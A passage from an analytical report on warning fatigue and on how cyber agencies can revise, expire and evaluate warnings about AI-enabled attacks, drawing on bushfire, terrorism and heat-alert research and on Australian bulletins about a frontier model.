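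Fatigue was highest at the start of the season and then fell. Bushfire CRC's *Warning fatigue is not a myth* (2014) attributes this to media stories during the winter, which had already tired people of the subject before the official warnings began. Mackie inferred this partly from what respondents wrote, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. Fatigue may also have appeared to fall because people who were sick of the subject dropped out of the survey. If she was right, people can tire of a subject before an agency sends its first warning. By the time of the Five Eyes statement in June 2026, hospital managers had been reading about Mythos Preview for more than two months, so an official warning had to add to what they had already read.

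Some of the weariness in Mackie's interviews came from impractical advice. One woman said the fire service had told her to rake up her leaves, but she lived in a forest and they were all back the next day. Another resident had planned to go to the nearest official safe zone and found a construction site there. A hospital's IT team of four might feel the same about advice to install updates every day. Repeating such advice would add to the helplessness Mackie measured.

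#### The American colour scale

In March 2002, after the 11 September attacks, the US government introduced a five-colour scale for the risk of terrorism, from green (low) to red (severe). The level began at yellow and never went lower. The government raised it to orange several times, and in August 2006 briefly raised it to red for flights from Britain. The level for air travel then stayed at orange until the government ended the scale in 2011.

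A traveller who saw orange at the airport every month for more than four years learned nothing from seeing it again. She couldn't tell from the colour what the danger was, where it was or what she should do about it. Officials had little reason to lower the level, because the public would blame them if an attack followed. A task force that reviewed the scale in 2009 found that people were at best indifferent to it and at worst had no confidence in it.

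In April 2011 the Department of Homeland Security replaced its colour-coded threat levels with alerts about specific, credible threats. Each alert was to describe the threat, recommend what to do and end on a stated date unless the department extended it. The criteria were so strict that the department issued no alerts in more than four years. In December 2015 it added bulletins for more general dangers, also with expiry dates.

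This was a clear improvement, because the expiry date forced officials to reconsider each bulletin. But officials can still be unwilling to end a warning, and the department went on to renew its general warning about terrorism roughly every six months for several years.

#### What the NCSC advised in 2022

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) faced a similar problem as the war in Ukraine continued after Russia's invasion in February 2022. It had told organisations to strengthen their defences, and in July it published guidance, *Maintaining a sustainable strengthened cyber security posture*, on how to keep this up without exhausting staff. It warned that long periods of extra work could harm people's wellbeing, reduce productivity and lead to more mistakes.

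It advised organisations to make sure the basics were in place and to revisit decisions they had made in the first rush. It advised leaders to delegate everyday decisions so they could concentrate on the longer term. Managers were to spread the work evenly, give frontline staff time to recover and look out for people who were struggling.

Revisiting early decisions is probably the most useful of these for the hospital. In March, its duty manager cut off remote access for nearly everyone, at a cost of £10,000 a week, and a technician began reading the login records by hand every evening. Neither measure can go on for a year. The hospital could keep most of the protection by replacing the cutoff with a permanent list of approved addresses and having its monitoring company check the login records.

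### What the 4,400 warnings were

ASD issued more than 4,400 warnings "about potentially malicious activity" in a year, according to The Straits Times. That looks like an extreme case of overload. The total was up 80%, which implies about 2,400 warnings the year before. The newspaper took the figure from ASD's yearly report on cyber threats and gave no breakdown.

The wording suggests that most were notices to particular organisations about suspicious activity that concerned them. Nothing in it indicates that they were public alerts or were about AI. The average of 12 a day therefore covers everything the agency sent, and a given hospital may have received one notice or none. The increase could mean that there were more attacks, that detection improved or that the agency became more willing to notify people. If these were individual notices, they were the least tiring kind of warning, because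 each recipient had a reason to read theirs.

General alerts from several senders are a more likely cause of overload. Allens' *Board and management briefing preparing for Mythos class threats* (2026) notes that letters from the financial regulators APRA and ASIC made similar points. An Australian bank could also have read three ASD bulletins on frontier models, the Five Eyes statement and ASD's July guidance. That would be seven messages giving much the same advice to IT staff who already had more repairs than they could manage.

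The Department of Home Affairs also advised government bodies to put security basics before frontier models, according to GovTech Review's *Getting the basics right* (2026). A month earlier, ASD had told organisations that the basics were no longer enough and that they should consider using AI to defend themselves.

One agency could keep a single page of current advice, and the others could link to it. The sender could also agree with recipients on how to contact them. It might phone the hospital only about something that needs action within a week, and put everything else in a monthly letter. The head of IT would then know that a call was urgent before hearing the details.

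### Revising a warning

Repeating a message unchanged can also make people doubt it. *Reconceiving Domestic Burning Controls* studied air-quality alerts meant to influence when people burn fuel at home. Some alerts hardly changed, and users began to question the data behind them. When the study ended, 40% said they would keep using the system and 42% said "maybe". An agency can reduce this doubt by adding a line such as "Reviewed on 1 March, no change", which shows that somebody is still checking.

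Warnings need some repetition because people change jobs and overlook messages, but the second email that Li and colleagues sent to network operators had no effect. Reminders probably help most, and bore people least, if they go only to organisations that have not yet acted.

#### Australia's bulletins of 9 and 30 April

On 9 April 2026, two days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, ASD (2026) published a bulletin that relied mainly on the company's own account of the model. On 30 April, ASD (2026) published an update based on independent evidence, repeating most of its advice with some changes.

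| Subject | 9 April | 30 April |
|---|---|---|
| Systems open to outside networks | Reduce exposure | Reduce exposure |
| Software updates | "Patch everyday", and consider every update whatever its severity | Install them promptly |
| Software without supplier support | Remove or replace it | Nothing specific |
| Several layers of defence | Yes | Yes |
| Using AI to find flaws | For organisations that develop software | For organisations in general, where appropriate |
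| Incident response plans | Not among the measures | Keep them up to date and rehearse them |

In three weeks, ASD had learned from AISI that Mythos Preview was the first model to link single tasks into a complete attack, though it was not dramatically better than earlier models at the tasks themselves. It had also learned that Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws the model found in Firefox, none of a new kind, and that researchers had used cheap open-weight models to reproduce many of the model's methods for finding flaws. ASD concluded that it was no longer safe to assume attackers would be many months behind.

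ASD also acknowledged the limits of AISI's test, such as the lack of active defenders. It added that the model often failed on more complex networks, particularly where office systems were separated from industrial ones, and took this as a sign that existing defences still work. That conclusion went further than the evidence, since the model had got stuck in the office part of AISI's industrial range, and a later checkpoint completed the range.

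The conclusion about attackers' delay also needed to be qualified. The research with open-weight models was about finding flaws, which is only one part of an attack, and AISI later measured a lag of four to seven months on a broader set of tasks.

The second bulletin did much right as a revision. ASD linked it to the first and separated what it had learned from what readers should do. It also said that developments had confirmed its original advice, so readers who had acted on the first bulletin could feel that the effort had been worthwhile.

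But she would still have had to compare the two lists to find out what was new. ASD didn't explain why "Patch everyday" had become "promptly", so a hospital that had arranged daily updates couldn't tell whether to continue. A short note at the top would have helped:

> Our advice of 9 April stands. We have added one measure for everyone, which is to rehearse your plan for a cyber attack. If you have already done this, you don't need to do anything more today.

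ASD (2026) came closer to this in a later update, writing near the top that its advice remained "largely unchanged". The new information was that harnesses, the software that coordinates one or more AI models, can make mid-range models perform as well as the best ones. That matters to a forecaster because criminals may not need to wait for a better model, but a hospital without programmers had little reason to read beyond the opening. Version numbers would prevent confusion over which update is meant, as with the previous one, which ASD dated to 8 May although the bulletin is dated 30 April.

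Outright mistakes need to be corrected much faster than three weeks. In 2020 a duty officer in Ontario mistakenly sent an alert about a nuclear power plant, and the province took 108 minutes to send a correction, according to Down To Earth's *False alerts — like the one sent during the Greater Los Angeles wildfires*. If a cyber agency names the wrong product, hospitals may disconnect something they need. The agency should have a correction procedure ready and send the correction to everyone who received the error.

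### When there is no all-clear

A general warning about AI capability has no natural end, because the capability keeps rising, although organisations can still reduce their own risk by repairing their systems. If an agency cancels the warning, readers may think the danger has passed, but if it leaves the warning in place, they will stop noticing it, as American travellers did with the orange terrorism alert level.

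One solution is to raise the baseline. The agency announces once that the protections it used to recommend for emergencies are now standard, and regulators and insurers add them to their requirements. The hospital would keep its second login check and night-time monitoring permanently, and nobody would need to remind it that the threat was "heightened". The alert can then end without anyone claiming the danger has gone. However, the baseline will need to rise again. At AISI's February rate, models would handle cyber tasks about six times as long after a year, so a standard that regulators revise every five years would fall far behind. Small organisations would also need money to meet the standard.

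Above the baseline, the agency would write only when it could name a new group at risk, a new action for the reader or an earlier deadline. A new record on a test range would not be enough on its own. By that rule, ASD's first bulletin justified an alert, while the second needed only a short notice and the third could have gone to software developers. A series of small changes, none worth an alert, could add up to a large one, so the agency should also review its advice at fixed times.

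Expiry dates can set those times, provided that renewal takes some effort. An official who wants to extend a warning could be required to state what has happened since the last one, what has changed and which measures readers can now stop. If she renews it twice with no change, the advice belongs in the baseline and the warning should end. This rule would have prevented a series like the American terrorism bulletins, which went on for years.

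The warning to hospitals in the earlier example expires on 30 June 2027. Suppose that by then an open-weight model has taken over a hardened test network. The agency's next message might read, again with illustrative figures:

> This replaces our warning of December 2026. In May, a model that anyone can download took over a hardened test network. For hospitals with an old remote-access system and no extra protection, we now put the chance of a successful attack by December 2028 at 6%, up from 5%. Our new advice is to order a replacement system by 14 July. You should keep the second login check and night-time monitoring permanently, and stop postponing other IT projects. This warning expires on 31 December 2027. After that, the advice may be out of date, but the danger may not be over.

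## Finding out whether the warning worked

The warning to hospitals covers the period to December 2028. The agency can then count how many of the 200 hospitals lost control of their networks, but the count alone won't show whether the warning worked. If few did, the forecast may have been too high, or attackers may have chosen other victims. A high count could mean that hospitals ignored the advice, or that they followed it and it didn't help. The agency therefore needs separate evidence on whether the forecast was right, whether the hospitals acted, and whether their action reduced the harm.

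### Scoring the forecast

For warnings that give no probability, forecasters usually report the hit rate, which is the share of harmful events that came after a warning, and the false-alarm ratio, which is the share of warnings that no harmful event followed. In the earlier example of 1,000 organisations, an agency that warned at a risk of 5% or more had 41 hits, 359 false alarms and 6 misses. Its hit rate was 41/47, or 87%, and its false-alarm ratio was 359/400, or 90%. If it had warned only at a risk of 50% or more, its hit rate would have been 21% and its false-alarm ratio 50%. An agency can improve either figure by moving its threshold, so it should always publish both.

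If the forecasts give probabilities, the agency can also check their calibration, but this takes many forecasts. Even if a perfectly calibrated forecaster gave each of 20 events a 60% chance, the number that happened would usually be between 8 and 16.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, gives a result from the first forecast. For N forecasts, where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the score is

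B = (1/N) Σ (p − o)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. In this invented example, an agency and a bolder colleague forecast the same four events.

| Event, by the end of 2027 | Agency | Colleague | Happened? | Agency's squared error | Colleague's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An open-weight model takes over a hardened test network | 75% | 95% | Yes | 0.063 | 0.003 |
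| Criminals take over a company network with an AI agent | 60% | 90% | Yes | 0.160 | 0.010 |
| Such an attack makes a British hospital postpone operations | 30% | 60% | No | 0.090 | 0.360 |
| Such an attack cuts off a city's water | 10% | 5% | No | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| Brier score | | | | 0.081 | 0.094 |

The colleague was closer on three of the four events but scored worse overall, because squaring gives extra weight to one large error. The score also gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate. Someone who believes an event is 60% likely can expect a score of 0.24 if she says so and a worse score, 0.40, if she claims to be certain.

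The Brier score is a poor way to judge forecasts of rare events. If attackers took over 10 of the 200 hospitals, a forecaster who had given each hospital a 5% risk would score 0.0475. A forecaster who had told every hospital it faced no risk would score 0.05, only slightly worse. Yet only the 5% forecast gave managers a reason to buy protection. An agency should therefore also work out how much its forecasts would have cost or saved recipients who followed them.

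#### What a warning needs before anyone can score it

A capability warning needs an event, a date and a probability. The Five Eyes statement that the timeline is "months" has none of these in a usable form. In November 2026, Britain predicted AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. That prediction has an event and a date but no probability, so people can check whether it came true but not whether it was well calibrated.

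The NCSC's forecast of May 2025 came closest, calling fully automated, advanced attacks by 2027 "unlikely" (25–35%). At the middle of that range, the forecast would score 0.09 if no such attack happened and 0.49 if one did. But "by 2027" could mean the start or the end of that year, and people could disagree about whether an attack was "advanced". A warning should also say who will decide whether the event happened, and on what evidence.

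The hospital warning has a similar problem. It gives a 5% chance that criminals using AI agents will take over the network, but investigators may not be able to tell whether an agent or a person did it. The agency could add a forecast for successful attacks of any kind through the old remote-access system, which would be much easier to check.

### Four attacks instead of ten

If each of the 200 hospitals has a 5% risk of losing control of its network, the agency would expect about 10 to do so. Suppose only four do. The table shows how well several explanations fit that result, assuming that attacks are independent and that the recommended protection halves a hospital's risk.

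| Explanation | Expected attacks | Chance of four or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was 5% and nobody acted | 10 | 3% |
| The risk was 5% and half the hospitals acted | 7.5 | 13% |
| The risk was 5% and every hospital acted | 5 | 44% |
| The risk was 2% and nobody acted | 4 | 63% |

Luck alone is unlikely to explain the count, but the count doesn't show whether the warning was very successful or the forecast was too high. The agency had given a plausible range of 2–10%, and at 2% the expected number of attacks is four.

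The count is even harder to interpret because real attacks would not be independent. Four attacks would show that criminals had a capable agent, so that count should be compared with the 17 expected in that case, not with the overall average of 10. But if one gang decided to concentrate on law firms, that alone could explain much of the shortfall.

Comparing hospitals that followed the advice with those that ignored it wouldn't show whether the warning worked either. Those that acted probably already had more staff and better defences, so they might have suffered fewer attacks even without the warning.

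### Warning some hospitals before others

The agency can avoid that problem by choosing at random which hospitals to phone first, as researchers did with the Heartbleed emails. Its 200 half-hour calls would take two people more than a week, so some hospitals would have to wait whatever the order.

Suppose that just before the second half get their calls, 45 of the first 100 hospitals have restricted access to their login pages, compared with 25 of the 100 still waiting. The agency would estimate that its calls had led about 20 of the first 100 hospitals to act, with a 95% interval of about 7 to 33.

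The agency still wouldn't know whether the action reduced harm, because successful attacks are too rare. Even if every hospital in one group halved its 5% risk and no hospital in the other acted, the agency would need about 900 hospitals in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also have to withhold the warning from the second group for two years, which would be indefensible.

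#### When a delay would be wrong

In this example, a short delay in December 2026 does little harm. The earliest plausible date for attacks is mid-April and the hospitals need six weeks to prepare, so a hospital that gets its call in January can still be ready.

Once criminals have the capability, each unprotected hospital has about a 0.3% chance of being successfully attacked in any two-week period. If protection halves the risk and hospitals could add it at once, delaying 100 calls by two weeks would allow an average of 0.16 extra successful attacks, or about £1.6 million in losses. In that case, the agency should warn everyone as fast as it can, starting with the hospitals most at risk. It should do the same when attackers are already using a particular flaw that the owner can close in minutes.

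The agency can still run an experiment without holding back the warning. For example, it could phone every hospital and then send a reminder two weeks later to half of them, chosen at random, or give a random half a technician to talk to.

### What heat alerts achieved

Researchers who study heat alerts have worked for years on how to tell whether a warning worked. They can't ask forecasters to withhold alerts at random, but they can compare equally hot days with and without an alert. Both kinds of day occur because the US National Weather Service issues alerts before the hot weather arrives, using imperfect forecasts, and its forecasters have some discretion.

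Weinberger, Wu and colleagues used this in *Heat warnings, mortality, and hospital admissions among older adults* (2021) to study Americans aged 65 and over in 2,817 counties from 2006 to 2016. They matched 92,029 alert days with days without alerts in the same county and month whose heat index, which combines temperature and humidity, was within 2°F.

| Outcome | Difference on alert days | 95% interval |
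|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 0.5% higher | 0.3% lower to 1.3% higher |
| Hospital admissions for fluid and electrolyte disorders | 4.0% higher | 1.5% to 6.5% higher |
| Hospital admissions for heat stroke and similar causes | 9.4% higher | 3.8% to 15.2% higher |

The alerts didn't measurably reduce deaths. But deaths on the days in the study were only 1.1% higher than on cooler days, so there were few extra deaths to prevent. The interval is consistent with alerts preventing about a quarter of those deaths, but not most of them. The researchers also couldn't match 45% of alert days, which tended to be the hottest, and alerts may do more good on those. Or people may have learned from earlier alerts to protect themselves on any hot day.

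#### Why a good warning can raise the count

Weinberger and colleagues suggest that admissions rose because alerts helped people recognise their symptoms and seek care. *Heat alerts and emergency department utilization* (Luque-García, Enaworu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in San Diego. Heat-related emergency visits were 36% higher on days with a heat warning, after adjusting for temperature, though the interval ran from 4% to 78%. The study also sorted alerts from 2012 to 2016 into hits, false alarms and misses, and found that accuracy made little difference to the number of visits.

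A cyber agency could also see reported break-ins rise because its warning worked. Hospitals that take the warning seriously will look for intruders, and some will find one who got in months earlier. The agency should record when each break-in began as well as when the hospital reported it.

#### Where alerts seem to do more

An earlier study led by Weinberger, *Effectiveness of National Weather Service heat alerts in preventing mortality* (2018), covered 20 American cities from 2001 to 2006. Deaths were 0.5% lower on alert days, with an interval from 2.8% lower to 1.9% higher. Only Philadelphia had a statistically clear reduction, of 4.4%. If the alerts were the cause, they saved about 45 lives a year there, with an interval from 3 to 84.

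With 20 cities, chance would produce at least one result that favourable about 40% of the time. But other researchers had already linked Philadelphia's alerts to fewer deaths in the 1990s. New York's alerts trigger measures such as opening air-conditioned shelters, and hospital admissions for heat-related illness among older people fell after the city lowered its alert threshold. This is some evidence that alerts work better when they trigger a plan made in advance.

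Studies that compare deaths before and after a warning system began tend to be more favourable. *Are heat warning systems effective?* (Toloo, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 15 studies, six of which reported fewer heat deaths after the system began. One study valued saving 117 lives at $468 million, compared with running costs of $210,000. But deaths may also have fallen because more people had air conditioning or took more care in the heat.

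In *The Use of a Quasi-Experimental Study on the Mortality Effect*, Heo, Nori-Sarma and colleagues (2019) used a difference-in-differences analysis in Korea, which compares changes in a group that received alerts with changes in one that didn't. They found no clear reduction in total deaths across seven cities. A cyber agency that counted exposed systems before and after an alert, without a comparison group, would probably overestimate the alert's effect.

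### England's heat-health alerts

English heat-health alerts are closer to the hospital warning because they are meant for organisations. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) issues them with the Met Office, mainly to health and social care professionals, according to the Met Office's *Heat-health Alert service*. The service began in 2004 and became impact-based in 2023.

Williams, Erens and colleagues studied the older version in *Evaluation of the Heatwave Plan for England* (2019). They found no evidence that the relationship between temperature and deaths had changed substantially since 2004. More heat-related deaths happened outside alert periods than during them, so even perfect alerts could have prevented only some of the harm. Many frontline staff took few or none of the recommended actions during an alert, and managers had few ways to check what their organisations had done.

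The impact-based version has had good reviews from its users. The University of Surrey's *Weather-health alert system is a success, but colour-coded confusion still remains* (2025) reports that the change was working well after a year, apart from some confusion over the colours. Madera, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *How to evaluate England’s Weather-Health Alerting system*, found that most registered users were members of the public, although the alerts are meant for professionals. The paper also sets out a framework for a full evaluation. These studies provide much more evidence on who receives the alerts and whether they find them useful than on whether fewer people die.

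#### Half the expected deaths

England had a real example of the problem with the 200 hospitals in 2025. UKHSA's model predicted 3,039 heat-related deaths based on past summers, but the observed figure was 1,504 (95% interval 936 to 2,072), according to UKHSA's *Heat mortality monitoring report, England* (2026). The agency said that alerts and the response to them might have helped, or a warm spring might have got people into good habits early, but its analysis couldn't identify the cause.

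The alerts probably don't explain the whole gap. Deaths were below the prediction even in a hot spell in July when UKHSA issued no alert, though that difference could be chance. In 2024, under the same alert system, there were 1,311 deaths, 282 more than predicted, according to UKHSA's *Heat mortality monitoring report, England* (2025).

UKHSA's *Interim heat mortality monitoring report, England* (2026) gives a provisional total of 5,258 heat deaths for summer 2026, the highest since monitoring began in 2016. The summer also had a record 41 days of extreme heat, so the high total doesn't show that the alerts failed. UKHSA is leaving the comparison with predicted deaths to its annual report, due in early 2027.

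Until 2025, UKHSA's definition of a hot spell depended partly on whether it had issued an alert. It now uses temperature alone, so it also counts deaths in hot spells for which it issued no alert. A cyber agency should likewise look for break-ins at hospitals it never warned, or it will overlook cases where it should have issued a warning.

### What a cyber agency can measure now

*Improving heat risk communication in England* (Khosravi, Assan and Scott, 2026) reports that most organisations judge their heat messages by website traffic, social media engagement and news coverage. Those figures can be high even if nobody acts on the messages. In the same research, 40.7% of people who remembered seeing a heat-health alert said they had done nothing to protect themselves. ClimateXChange's *Effective public health messaging for adverse weather events*, an evidence review for Scotland, found that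 few studies link messages directly to health outcomes.

A cyber agency has an advantage here, because it can see some of what recipients do without asking them.

| Measure | What the agency learns | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scans of login pages before and after the notice | Whether hospitals disconnect or restrict their systems | Night-time monitoring, and hospitals that only blocked the scanner |
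| Time to fix | How many hospitals are ready before the likely attack date | Whether the fix works |
| Follow-up calls or surveys | What hospitals did inside their networks, and why some did nothing | Hospitals that don't answer, and exaggerated answers |
| Authorised test attacks on a sample | Whether the protection stops an intruder | Methods that criminals use and testers don't |

The scans should begin several weeks before the first notice so the agency can see how fast hospitals were already closing their login pages.

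Reported repair times can easily mislead. If half the hospitals repair their systems in a median of 10 days and the other half never do, "a median of 10 days" describes only the hospitals that acted. It would be more informative to report the share of all hospitals that had protection in place by 12 April, the deadline in the warning.

In surveys, the agency should ask what people have done, not what they intend to do. Most frontline staff in the evaluation by Williams and colleagues said they knew how to protect patients in a heatwave, yet many reported taking few of the recommended steps. "On what date did you add the second login check?" is better than "How likely are you to add one?" The agency can also compare some of the answers with its scans. Hospitals that did nothing are worth phoning even if they ignored the survey, because the remedy depends on whether they lacked money, staff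 or interest.

Test attacks are the most practical way to find out whether the protection reduces harm. The agency doesn't have to wait for criminals to choose a hospital, so it needs a much smaller sample. If the protection cut the success rate from one third to one sixth, tests on about 100 hospitals with it and 100 without would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The hospitals would have to agree, and the testers would have to avoid disrupting care. The agency could combine the result with the number of hospitals that acted because of the calls to get a reasonable estimate of how many successful attacks the warning could prevent.

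The general AI alerts of 2026 are much harder to evaluate. Agencies published them to everyone at once, which left no comparison group, and recipients were also reading about AI attacks in the news. The Five Eyes statement also set no measurable target. Before its next warning, an agency could record the state of recipients' systems and decide how many repairs would count as success.
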